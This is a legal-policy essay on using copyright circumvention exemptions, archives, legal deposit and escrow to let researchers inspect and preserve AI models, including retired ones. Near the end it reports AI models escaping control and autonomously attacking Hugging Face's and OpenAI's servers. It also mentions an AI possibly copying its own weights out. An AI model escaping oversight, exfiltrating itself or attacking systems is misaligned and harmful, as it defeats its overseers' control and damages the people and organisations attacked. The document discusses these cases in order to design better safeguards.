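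Rounds are three years apart, so someone who discovers a need just after a petition deadline waits about 36 months for the next one and another 14 for the rule, or 50 months in all. If needs arise evenly over the cycle, the average wait is 32 months, with 18 before the deadline and 14 after it. On the usual timetable, someone who discovered a need on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2 would have to petition in about August 2029 and wait until October 2030 for the rule.

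An exemption covers a class of works and not a single model, so the procedure is better than these figures make it look. Congress warned against defining classes too narrowly. For example, the U.S. Copyright Office says that "motion pictures" could be a class but Westerns could not. If the Librarian adopted an exemption for generative AI programs in October 2027, it would cover a model released in 2028 from its first day. Renewal is also fairly easy, so researchers would face the long wait mainly once.

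The procedure is therefore too slow to address one dangerous model that people are using now. The delay matters less for a standing permission, if researchers could describe the class well enough to include products not yet invented.

### Lost sales and bad reviews

An inspection can drive away a developer's customers in two ways. Suppose a researcher shows that a hiring model marks down women's applications, and employers cancel their subscriptions. Or suppose the researcher uses the model's answers to train a cheaper one, and employers switch to that. Copyright law treats these losses differently, even though the developer might lose the same amount of money.

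The leading authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). The music publisher Acuff-Rose had sued the group 2 Live Crew over its rap parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Because the parody was commercial, an appeals court presumed that it would harm the market for the original. The Supreme Court rejected that presumption. It explained that a parody does the relevant kind of harm if people buy it as a substitute for the original. If the parody is so cutting that nobody wants the original any more, the owner's loss doesn't count, just as the loss from "a scathing theater review" doesn't.

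On this reasoning, if employers cancel after reading the bias study, their cancellations are not evidence against fair use, because the researcher has criticised the product without offering a replacement.

The Court also refused to let copyright owners claim a market for criticism of their own works, because creators seldom license people to attack them. In a separate opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy cited an article by Judge Richard Posner, who had pointed out that an owner may want to suppress criticism even when that is bad for society. An AI developer might argue that its position differs from a songwriter's because it already hires outside testers, so uninvited inspectors undercut a real market for access. If the developer chose the testers and controlled what they could publish, a court would probably doubt that this was a market for criticism.

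Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers, can be inexpensive. In 2023, a Stanford group trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. In 2025, another group built a model called s1 by improving an existing model's reasoning with only 1,000 examples, including worked solutions from a Google model. A bias test with a thousand pairs of job applications produces 2,000 answers, so the number of queries is a poor way to tell an inspector from a competitor. The content of the answers and how people use them matter more.

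Copyright may not prevent distillation, in which a new model is trained on an existing model's answers. It protects a program's expression, such as its code, but not its abilities. The new model needn't contain any of the old one's code or weights, and the answers may have no human author. But the exemption procedure has its own market factor, which concerns the effect of circumvention on "the market for or value of" copyrighted works. Those words are broad enough to include customers lost to a distilled rival and, read literally, could even include customers lost to a bad review. Perlmutter didn't read them that way in 2024, when she found that the AI petition's effect on the market was neutral.

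Research can also mix criticism with something closer to substitution. Suppose a group publishes a paper that quotes 20 of a model's answers and releases another 50,000 so that others can check its statistics. The paper is criticism and the larger set supports it, but a competitor could also train on that set. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a similar mixture in 2 Live Crew's song, which was both a parody and a rap version that might compete with other rap versions. It said that courts should look at both aspects. A court following this approach would probably ask separately whether the group needed to release the 50,000 answers.

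The Court acknowledged that it can be hard to tell which kind of harm has occurred, and suggested looking in such cases at how much of the new work is criticism and how much is copying. This favours studies based on queries over those that copy all of a model's weights, even though a study of the internals may need them all.

A person with a complete copy of the weights can run the model without paying the developer, so they don't need distillation to avoid payment. Courts are wary of complete copies that can do the same job as the original. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books was not fair use, although it considered the lending noncommercial. In the 2024 rulemaking, the software archives said their case was different because the programs they held were out of commerce. An inspector of a live model can't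 make that argument, and would have to rely on having a different purpose from ordinary users and never using the copy for ordinary work.

The U.S. Supreme Court also requires courts to consider what would happen if the practice became widespread. A thousand laboratories could test the same chatbot for bias without taking any customers from its developer. But if each of them had the weights, some would probably start using the model for routine coding and stop paying for their accounts.

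### What the custodian would hold

A leaked archival game may cost its publisher some sales of a product it no longer offers, but leaked weights from a frontier model could harm people with no connection to the developer or the researcher. Anyone with suitable hardware could run the model, and further training could remove much of its safety training. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations because of what the model can do in cybersecurity and biology. If the weights leaked, Anthropic would permanently lose control over who could use those abilities.

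The archival exemptions require "reasonable digital security measures". That may be enough for a museum whose holdings interest mainly collectors and hobbyists. A laboratory that held a frontier model would also have to worry about criminal groups and foreign intelligence services. Few universities have experience defending a single file against such attackers.

The risk also grows with the number of custodians. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of a leak in any year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18 percent in a year (1 − 0.98^10) and about 45 percent over the three years of an exemption. A leaked game can hurt one publisher, but a single leak of a dangerous model might undo everyone else's precautions.

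The exemption procedure isn't well suited to weighing this danger to the public. Its market factor concerns the value of copyrighted works, so the Register would have to consider the danger under the last, open-ended factor.

The size of the danger depends on the research. A group that only sends queries to the model has no weights to secure, although it might still have to protect a method for getting weapon instructions. Researchers could also study the weights on the developer's own computers, which would avoid creating another copy. But the developer would have to grant them access, and they would then have no access control to bypass.

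### Versions that disappear

People who preserve digital works have some good replies to these objections. One is that a live product can consist of many short-lived versions. If a developer updates a chatbot in June and again in September under the same name, a researcher in October can no longer check a claim about the June version. The product is still on sale, but an archivist would recognise the disappearance of that version as a loss.

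Petitioners in the current round make a similar complaint about films and television. Van der Sar, in *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content*, describes a petition by Zakaria Zerhouane about anime that has disappeared from American streaming services. Zerhouane says the services give "no advance removal notice", so viewers can't finish or preserve the works. He wants permission to bypass the services' encryption, regional blocks and session controls for personal, noncommercial use. The petition also covers discs from distributors that no longer exist.

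By recommending this exemption, the Register would accept that people may preserve something they had only been able to stream. That would be a significant change, and Van der Sar notes that the Register has repeatedly declined related requests to copy discs into newer formats. The exemption would still do little for researchers who want a model's internals, because a chatbot's provider never sends the weights to users, whereas a streaming service sends an encrypted film to the viewer's device, which decrypts it.

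When old versions of a model disappear, the claim of loss becomes more convincing, but the researcher still has no copy. Their disappearance also only partly answers concerns about sales. A model's June version may be almost as good as its September version, so a working copy could replace a subscription to the current product. An archive's copy of a 1988 word processor is much less likely to compete with a new one. The commercial objection weakens as a withdrawn model ages, which is one reason to treat retired models separately.

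### Copying things while they are live

Web archives copy websites while they are still online, because the owners can change or delete pages at any time. The Internet Archive has done this since 1996. Television archives work similarly. In 1968 Vanderbilt University began recording the national networks' evening news, at a time when the networks kept few recordings of their own broadcasts. CBS sued Vanderbilt in 1973. Congress then included a provision in the Copyright Act of 1976 that lets libraries copy news programmes and lend out a limited number of copies.

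These examples show that preserving something current can be sensible and lawful. But in both, the archive copies what the owner has already sent out. Vanderbilt's recorder received the whole broadcast, and a web crawler receives the same page as any visitor, without the private database behind it.

For a hosted model, the equivalent would be an archive of its answers. A library could send the same 5,000 prompts to every new version on the day of its release and store the answers. Researchers could then check whether the June version refused more requests about self-harm than the September version. The library would need permission under the provider's terms, or at least the provider's tolerance. But if Perlmutter was right that ordinary prompting isn't circumvention, the library wouldn't need an exemption from section 1201.

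Such an archive would be useful and probably fairly cheap. But it would not help with questions that nobody had thought to ask while the version was running, and it would contain nothing about the model's internals.

### Preservation without a dead work

Preservation does not require a work to be off the market. Libraries collect new books while shops are still selling them, and many countries require publishers to deposit copies. Even section 108 of the Copyright Act, from which the archival exemptions take several of their limits, has no market test for unpublished works. A library may copy an unpublished manuscript to preserve it if the manuscript is already in its collection.

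Section 1201 exemptions can cover works that are still commercially available. The U.S. Copyright Office's list of current exemptions includes car repair, phone unlocking and security research, all of which people can do with products still on sale. The requirement that a work be commercially unavailable is specific to the archival exemptions, so a petition for AI inspection could leave it out.

This reply refutes the claim that a live model can never qualify for an exemption, but it also removes most of the reason for using archives as a template. The market condition is important to the archival exemptions because it lets the Register assume that an unlocked copy will cost the owner little. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, it can sometimes recommend an exemption only because the class can be defined narrowly. Petitioners who dropped the condition would have to find another way to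 protect the developer's sales, such as a ban on using the unlocked model for anything except the study. Their petition would then resemble one for security research more than one for preservation.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the archives' original premises to five kinds of model that researchers might want to inspect.

| Model | Lawful copy? | Off the market? | Lost without a bypass? | Lawful use, no lost sales? | Safe custody? |
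|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted commercial model | No | No | Versions may disappear, but a bypass gives the user no copy | Probably for queries; doubtful for copied weights | Easy for queries; very hard for weights |
| Internal unreleased model | No | Never on it | Possibly, if the developer deletes it | Doubtful | Very hard |
| Open-weight model under a restrictive licence | Yes, if the researcher keeps to the licence | Usually not | No, because many people have copies | Probably for research, but the licence may forbid it | Matters little |
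| Encrypted model on a purchased device | Yes | Usually not | Not soon | Plausible but untested | Manageable |
| Leaked weights | No | Usually not | No, because copies are circulating | Doubtful | Matters less after a wide leak |

None of the five satisfies every premise. The internal model fits them worst, because outsiders can't even send it queries and may not know it exists. To inspect it without permission, they would have to break into the developer's network, and an exemption from section 1201 would not protect them from hacking and trade secret claims.

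A researcher who downloads an open-weight model usually has no access control to bypass. The obstacle is the licence, which might forbid publishing test results without the developer's approval. The researcher could then study every weight in the model and still risk a lawsuit for publishing the findings. An exemption from the ban on bypassing access controls would not override the licence, but a safe harbour that waived the clause would solve the problem.

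The phone with an encrypted model that summarises messages is the most promising case, because the researcher owns the phone and the encryption does control access to the model. A model small enough to run on a phone is also likely to be less dangerous than a frontier model, although a decrypted copy could spread as easily as any other file. An archival exemption wouldn't apply because the phone is still on sale, but a research exemption wouldn't need to require that the product be off the market.

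Two existing exemptions come close to covering this research. The one for jailbreaking phones lets owners run or remove software, which is a different purpose from studying how a model works. The one for good-faith security research would cover a search for flaws that let someone steal messages, but probably not a study of why the summaries distort dialect. A petition could ask for an exemption that covers such studies, but given Austin's experience with his one game, its supporters should bring evidence about several devices.

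Section 1201 has little bearing on people who study leaked weights if the files aren't encrypted. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. People who study such a copy may still face claims for copyright infringement, if copyright protects the weights, or for trade secret theft, if the weights are still secret and they know the copy was stolen.

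The archival exemptions require a lawfully acquired copy, so they don't cover leaked model weights. An archive that accepted leaked weights might even put its other work at risk, because an institution qualifies for the exemptions only if it builds its collections from lawfully acquired or licensed materials. Still, keeping honest researchers away from a model that criminals can already examine can seem perverse, and one more copy may add very little to the danger. This is a fair argument for a developer to waive its claims against people who report what they find.

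## Retired models, where preservation does apply

When a provider withdraws a hosted model, its customers lose all access at once. The case for preservation is then much stronger than for a live model, because the developer can no longer object that a preserved copy would replace subscriptions. But the only copies usually belong to the developer and its business partners, so an archive has no copy to preserve.

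### What a withdrawal ends

Suppose a bank used a hosted model in 2025 to summarise loan applications. In 2027 a rejected applicant suspects that the model described people with foreign names less favourably. The bank may still have the summaries, but the obvious test is to submit the same applications under different names, and nobody outside the developer can do that once the developer has retired the model. If the applicant sues, a court might order the developer to keep the model and allow tests, but a journalist with the same suspicion can't get such an order.

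Published research becomes harder to check for the same reason. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each in which another model played a troubled user. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the API, the interface that lets other software send queries to a model. Harmful behaviour included flattery and treating a delusion as true, and in ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of it as GPT-5.

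Their paper appeared in April 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. It had also planned to close the matching API version that month, after giving developers about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. A sceptic could grade the saved conversations again, which might be worthwhile because the two human graders agreed only moderately. But nobody outside OpenAI can now hold new conversations with the version ChatGPT's users had.

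The best-known disruption came in March 2023. OpenAI shut down Codex, its family of code-writing models, with three days' notice, according to Killed by OpenAI, an anonymous website that tracks the company's discontinued products. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out at the time that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers who applied.

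Developers now give more notice, but they retire models often. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that researchers lose access "for ongoing and comparative studies". OpenAI says it gives at least six months for generally available models, although it gave only three for GPT-4.1 and the last dated versions of GPT-4o. The table lists the main retirements of 2025 and 2026. The Gemini date comes from AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements*. Batista (2026) reported OpenAI's October shutdown in *Fim de uma era*.

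| Date | Models |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Claude Sonnet 3 |
| 28 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, both versions |
| 5 January 2026 | Claude Opus 3, with some continued access |
| February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 20 April 2026 | Claude Haiku 3 |
| 1 June 2026 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 15 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
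| 5 August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 23 October 2026 | Older versions of GPT-4 and o1 |
| 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GPT-5 and o3 are due to follow on 11 December 2026. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year, which is a short time to design a study, carry out the testing and complete peer review.

A shutdown also ends access to versions of a model that customers have retrained. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that the October shutdown would do this. A researcher who had retrained one of those models to see whether its safety training weakened would have lost access to the retrained version too.

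Sometimes a retired model remains available elsewhere for a while. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Amazon's cloud service listed Claude Haiku 3 for another 143 days after Anthropic retired it. That gives a researcher time to finish a study, but it doesn't replace an archive.

### Changes under the same name

A model can also change while it is still in service. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while the older GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 percent to 76.2 percent.

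Half of the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so its score of about 50 percent didn't mean it had become worse at arithmetic. It also no longer followed instructions to work through the problem step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so a careful user could have told them apart, but a user who requested just "GPT-4" could have been moved from one to the other without noticing.

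Kirgis and colleagues found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in "gpt-5-chat-latest", the name for OpenAI's current chat version of GPT-5, reversed between August and October 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because the August results came from another project, SpiralBench, whose method they had adapted. Users can also tell from the word "latest" that the model may change.

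The broadest monitoring study is *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible token. Some providers reveal the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour, the team sent each service the letter "x" and recorded these logarithms for the first token of the answer.

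The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because the provider's computers process different requests together. The team therefore compared averages over two adjacent periods of 24 readings. If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens seen, the size of the change is:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

They counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that service.

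The team followed 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models that companies were running on their own servers. The team found none in OpenAI's 19 services, and the sample didn't include Anthropic or Google. The method's strict threshold would have missed small changes, and it can't distinguish a change in weights from a change in hardware or software. When the team asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

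Two papers from 2026 report changes in model behavior under version names that are supposed to refer to a fixed model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* used a GPT-4o version dated August 2024 to judge AI agents that adapt to an evaluator's preferences. In May 2026 the evaluator's influence on the agents averaged 1.176 over eight runs, and in June it was zero in all eight. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the software that serves the model could have had the same effect.

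The second paper, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), used a Claude model under an identifier for which Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration. In June 2026 the model reasoned before answering in 59 percent of runs. Later it did so in every run, and it began refusing two veterinary questions. The paper concludes that keeping a model's weights fixed does not guarantee that its behavior stays the same.

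To reproduce what users experienced, an archive would need the hidden instructions, filters and settings around the model as well as its weights. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. Their comparison assumes that both used the same underlying model.

The weights are still worth having, because a library could store thousands of a model's answers and miss an important change inside it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice. But its activations had shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, and its answers shifted too once Kaplan switched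 off its reasoning. Kaplan deliberately changed a small model, so the result doesn't show how often providers' updates have hidden effects.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the model they are querying is the one a developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none made this possible. DeepSeek, for example, used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases over nineteen months. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already labels each version with a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents, so any alteration changes the code. An archive could use the same method to prove that its copy was the one the public had used.

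### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them, and the more speculative possibility that models have morally relevant preferences.

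Storing a retired model is easier than keeping it running. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To run it, the provider would need at least 25 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so these figures are only an illustration. According to Anthropic, the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number.

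Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still use the model on Anthropic's website and that others can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant "liberally". Outside researchers can therefore still study how Opus 3 answers. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every later model, but it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

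In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the November promise better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, but said that practical ways of preserving access were still missing. No other large developer appears to have matched the promise since. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which could help a well-funded laboratory, but it does not appear to have promised to keep its retired models' weights.

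The most important omission is access for outsiders. Dan Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, describes preservation and access as "twinned" responsibilities of research libraries. Anthropic has taken on preservation for all its released models but access, so far, mainly for one. Nobody outside the company can check that the weights are intact. The promise also doesn't cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic went bankrupt, or whether the company will keep the filters and hidden instructions that shaped each model's behaviour.

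### A downloaded model and a hosted one

The existing software exemption could help a library that already has a copy of a retired model. Suppose a university library bought a speech transcription model in 2023 as an encrypted package containing the weights and the program that runs them. The package had to contact the vendor's server each time it started. In 2026 the vendor stopped selling the model and switched off the server, so the library now has a lawful copy that it can't run or replace.

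This is very similar to the case of the novelist's word processor. The library could bypass the lock to preserve the program if it met the exemption's other conditions. Even if the weights don't count as a computer program, they could qualify as digital materials that depend on one.

If the library had only rented the model, the vendor might still argue that the library's right to the copy had expired. If the vendor sold a newer version, it might argue that the product was still available, although the newer version couldn't show how the old one had treated regional accents. The library also couldn't unlock the model for a researcher's audit, since preservation must be the only purpose of the bypass. It would have to preserve the model first and then let the researcher study the preserved copy. This distinction is rather artificial, but the exemption does allow research on preserved software.

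A library that had downloaded an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 wouldn't need the exemption, because its unlocked files would still work if DeepSeek withdrew the model.

The exemption can't do the same for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has withdrawn the model from its own service, which is a loss to outside research, but no library has its weights. Even if the Librarian of Congress adopted an exemption for Claude Opus 4 by name, an archive would have nothing to decrypt until someone gave it a copy.

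### Mandatory deposit in the United States

National libraries have long been able to get copies without relying on a publisher's goodwill. Under section 407 of the US Copyright Act, the copyright owner of a work published in the United States must normally deposit two copies for the Library of Congress within three months of publication. An owner who ignores a written demand can face a fine of up to $250 per work plus the price of the copies, and another $2,500 for wilful or repeated refusal.

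*Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) weakened this power. Valancourt is a small press that reprints neglected fiction and prints each book only when someone orders it. In 2018 the Copyright Office demanded copies of more than 300 of its books. Valancourt objected to printing them and giving them away. A federal appeals court agreed that the demand was an unconstitutional taking of private property, because copyright arises automatically and Valancourt was getting nothing in return for its books.

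The case was about printed books and doesn't settle whether the government could demand an electronic copy that costs almost nothing to make. Model weights would be harder to demand for other reasons. A developer that only lets users query its model has probably not published the weights, since publication requires distributing copies to the public. The Copyright Office also exempts works available only online from mandatory deposit, except for certain electronic serials and books that it demands. Copyright registration wouldn't provide a complete copy either, because for software the Office usually accepts excerpts of the source code with trade secrets blacked out.

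Congress could write a new deposit law for AI models, but developers would probably challenge it as a taking of their trade secrets. The Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but it also allowed the government to use data that a pesticide maker had submitted to register a product, if the maker knew the conditions when it applied. A deposit rule might therefore be safer if it offered something developers wanted in return, such as eligibility for government contracts, although a court would have to decide whether that exchange was fair.

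### Legal deposit in Britain

British law has a wider deposit system for electronic works. The Legal Deposit Libraries Act 2003 and regulations from 2013 cover both printed and electronic publications. Six libraries, including the British Library, can collect British websites automatically, and publishers must deliver certain other electronic works.

The system covers works that are still on sale, and the British Library can copy a website while its owner is still updating it. The law protects publishers by limiting how readers use the deposited copies.

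The British rules also address access controls more directly than section 1201 does. A publisher that has to deliver an electronic work may also have to supply the program and information a library needs to open it, in which case the library has no reason to bypass the controls.

British legal deposit probably doesn't cover hosted models. It applies to works that a publisher makes available to the public, and a chatbot's provider makes only the answers available. Whether open weights would qualify seems untested. To cover a model such as Claude Opus 4, Parliament would have to base the duty to deposit on offering a service to the public rather than on publishing the model's files.

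### Escrow and public archives

Developers might accept escrow more readily than deposit in a library. Businesses already use escrow for important software. The supplier leaves its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if, for instance, the supplier goes bankrupt. This protects the customer without giving them access to the code while the supplier is still operating.

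A similar arrangement for models might work like this:

1. When the developer releases a model, it gives an encrypted copy of the weights to an independent holder, with the software and settings needed to run them.
2. It publishes a hash of the deposited files, so that anyone can later check that nobody has altered them.
3. A different organisation holds the decryption key.
4. After the model retires, approved researchers run tests on the holder's computers and take away results, but not weights.

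No national library or government appears to run such a scheme for frontier models. The nearest recent proposal is for public release. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a plan that GPT-4o enthusiast BlueBeba posted on X on 7 October 2026. BlueBeba wants OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, while keeping its training data, training methods and internal tools private.

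Public release would solve the access problem completely, and OpenAI wouldn't have to keep paying to run the model. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release. The complaint is fair as far as sales are concerned. But release is irreversible, and Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest a reason for caution, since people could run GPT-4o as a companion for vulnerable users without whatever protections OpenAI had added in ChatGPT. Escrow would let researchers study the model's behaviour as a companion without giving everyone the model.

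Weights held in escrow could still be stolen, even from a library. In October 2023 criminals broke into the British Library's systems, stole about 600 gigabytes of data and put much of it online. The attack also disrupted readers' access to electronic deposit collections for months. A specialist holder that kept the weights offline would be safer, but it would still have to load them onto a computer, even if an isolated one, whenever somebody wanted to run a test.

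Some models may be too dangerous to keep. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve weights if a model turns out to have dangerous enough capabilities, for example in making biological weapons, because outsiders could steal the weights or an AI system could copy them out. An escrow agreement would make destruction harder, since the developer would have to persuade the holder to delete its copy too. The agreement could include an emergency procedure for this, but someone would have to make sure the developer couldn't use it to destroy embarrassing evidence.

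The running cost is more manageable, because an archive doesn't have to serve millions of users. It could leave most models in storage and rent chips for a week when a research group had an approved project. Somebody would still have to maintain old software and pay staff to review applications. Charging developers a fee at deposit could cover some of this, but the fee would be harder on small companies unless only large ones had to deposit their models.

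Delaying researchers' access could reduce the danger of misuse. The British regulations let a publisher ask for a delay of up to three years if earlier access would unreasonably harm its interests. For AI models, the length of the delay could depend on how the deposited model compares with open-weight ones, because a leak adds much less danger once anyone can download a more capable model. But a long delay would make the archive less useful to people like the rejected loan applicant, who may have only a few years to sue.

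## Whether the limits on sharing copies should carry over

Archives have to keep unlocked games on their premises, and for other software they may serve one remote user at a time for each copy they own. Both limits apply to copies of a work. An inspector of an AI system may want to share other things too. Suppose a laboratory has decrypted the small model that a phone uses to summarise messages, and has found that the summaries distort messages written in dialect. It could pass on:

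- the weights;
- access to the model on the laboratory's own computers;
- outputs and transcripts, such as the test messages and their summaries;
- findings, such as how often the summaries go wrong and why;
- tools and methods, such as the testing code and the program that decrypted the file.

A separate exemption, for researchers who analyse films and books by computer, is a better guide to handling model weights and access to them than the archival rules are, because it treats sending somebody a copy very differently from letting them log in.

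### Logging in to another university's collection

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in a large collection of works. One researcher used it to study how films from 1980 to 2022 represented gender, race and guns, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. Film discs and e-books usually have locks, so in 2021 the Librarian of Congress adopted two exemptions, one for films and one for literary works, that let researchers at nonprofit universities bypass the locks to build such collections. Neither exemption covers an AI model, because the one for literary works excludes computer programs, but a petition for AI inspection could borrow their design.

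The 2021 rules let researchers at other universities use a collection only to collaborate with the people who built it or to replicate their research. Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, later explained that collaborating meant working on the same project. This was a problem for a University of Chicago laboratory with a large collection of American fiction, because outsiders constantly asked to use it for their own projects, which the laboratory didn't have the expertise to join.

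In 2023 three groups asked for permission to share collections for independent research: the Library Copyright Alliance, the American Association of University Professors, and Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to reach a wide audience. They wanted to let outsiders log in to the host's servers and also to send them copies. Perlmutter called logging in "access" and sending copies "distribution". In October 2024 she recommended allowing access but not distribution.

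The University of Rochester already ran a film collection this way. An outside researcher had to request access to the platform, and then a collaborator had to invite them into a particular research group. The researcher could work with the films there but couldn't download them.

The 2024 rule doesn't require the outsider's university to own the films. It also doesn't limit how many people may log in at once, whereas an archive with three copies of a program can serve only three remote users at a time. The difference makes sense because an archive's users use the program itself, while text-mining researchers use the films as data.

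NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, supported the whole request, including the sharing of copies, in its letter to the U.S. Copyright Office. Perlmutter's narrower version seems likely to last until 2030, since the Association of Research Libraries reported in October that she intends to recommend renewing it (ARL, 2026). *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, by Authors Alliance and the Library Copyright Alliance, mentions researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth who rely on the exemption for literary works, and interest from smaller institutions such as Haverford College.

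### Why Perlmutter would not allow copies

Her main reason was the effect on the market. She saw no meaningful extra risk of piracy if outside researchers could log in but not download anything, and she didn't think their access would replace purchases or interfere with licensing, as leaked copies might.

The petitioners had proposed no limit on how many universities could receive a collection or pass it on. They said sender and recipient would both be responsible for security, but gave no details. Perlmutter was inclined to agree with the film studios that later recipients would know less about the rules and have less reason to protect "an asset they were simply given".

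The U.S. Copyright Office and Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* both note that nobody had reported a security breach under the 2021 exemptions. This is good evidence that universities can protect collections they built themselves. It is weaker evidence that shared copies would be safe, because on Perlmutter's reading the exemptions had never allowed universities to send copies to each other.

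To meet the exemption's security standard, a host can use either measures that universities and all the interested copyright owners have agreed on or the measures it uses for its own highly confidential information. Nobody in the 2024 proceeding mentioned such an agreement, so in practice universities use their own standards. Bowdoin College, for example, used a network that had to pass internal and external security audits every year.

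This is stricter than the "reasonable" security that archives must provide. The text-mining petitioners asked for a reasonableness test in 2021. Perlmutter rejected it because a collection might contain thousands of works, and a breach could do so much damage that researchers should not choose their own precautions.

Copyright owners can also ask a host about its security if they reasonably believe that it holds their work, and since 2024 their trade associations can ask on their behalf. This power can be abused. During the 2024 round, associations sent researchers poorly targeted letters, including some from the film studios' association to people who studied only texts. Perlmutter wrote that a two-week deadline for a reply might not be reasonable.

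### Who should hold the weights

A ban on sending copies makes sense for the weights of a hosted model, but a requirement that researchers work on the host's premises doesn't. A visitor in the host's building with a memory stick may be more dangerous than a remote user who can't download anything. An exemption or a contract should therefore limit the number of copies and the ways data can leave the system, rather than the researcher's location.

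The text-mining security standard would also need to change. A university's most confidential information might be patient records, which few foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal. The weights of a frontier model are a more attractive target. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, described 38 ways of attacking model weights and advised developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems.

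*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also penetrated OpenAI's systems, gaining access to hundreds of stored secrets. This isn't evidence that anyone took model weights, but a university that held a frontier model would have to stop attacks like these, which succeeded against two AI companies.

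A better standard would require the host to protect the weights at least as well as the developer does. For frontier models, this would probably leave the weights with the developer or a few specialised hosts.

Hosting doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a researcher who can read a model's internals could try to copy them out piece by piece. One defence is to limit how much data can leave, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had started doing for its weights. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the host lets each research group take away one gigabyte a day. One group would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy the whole model. The phone's model might have three billion weights at half a byte each, or 1.5 gigabytes, and a dishonest visitor could copy it in two days. These sizes are illustrative, but data limits protect large models much better than small ones.

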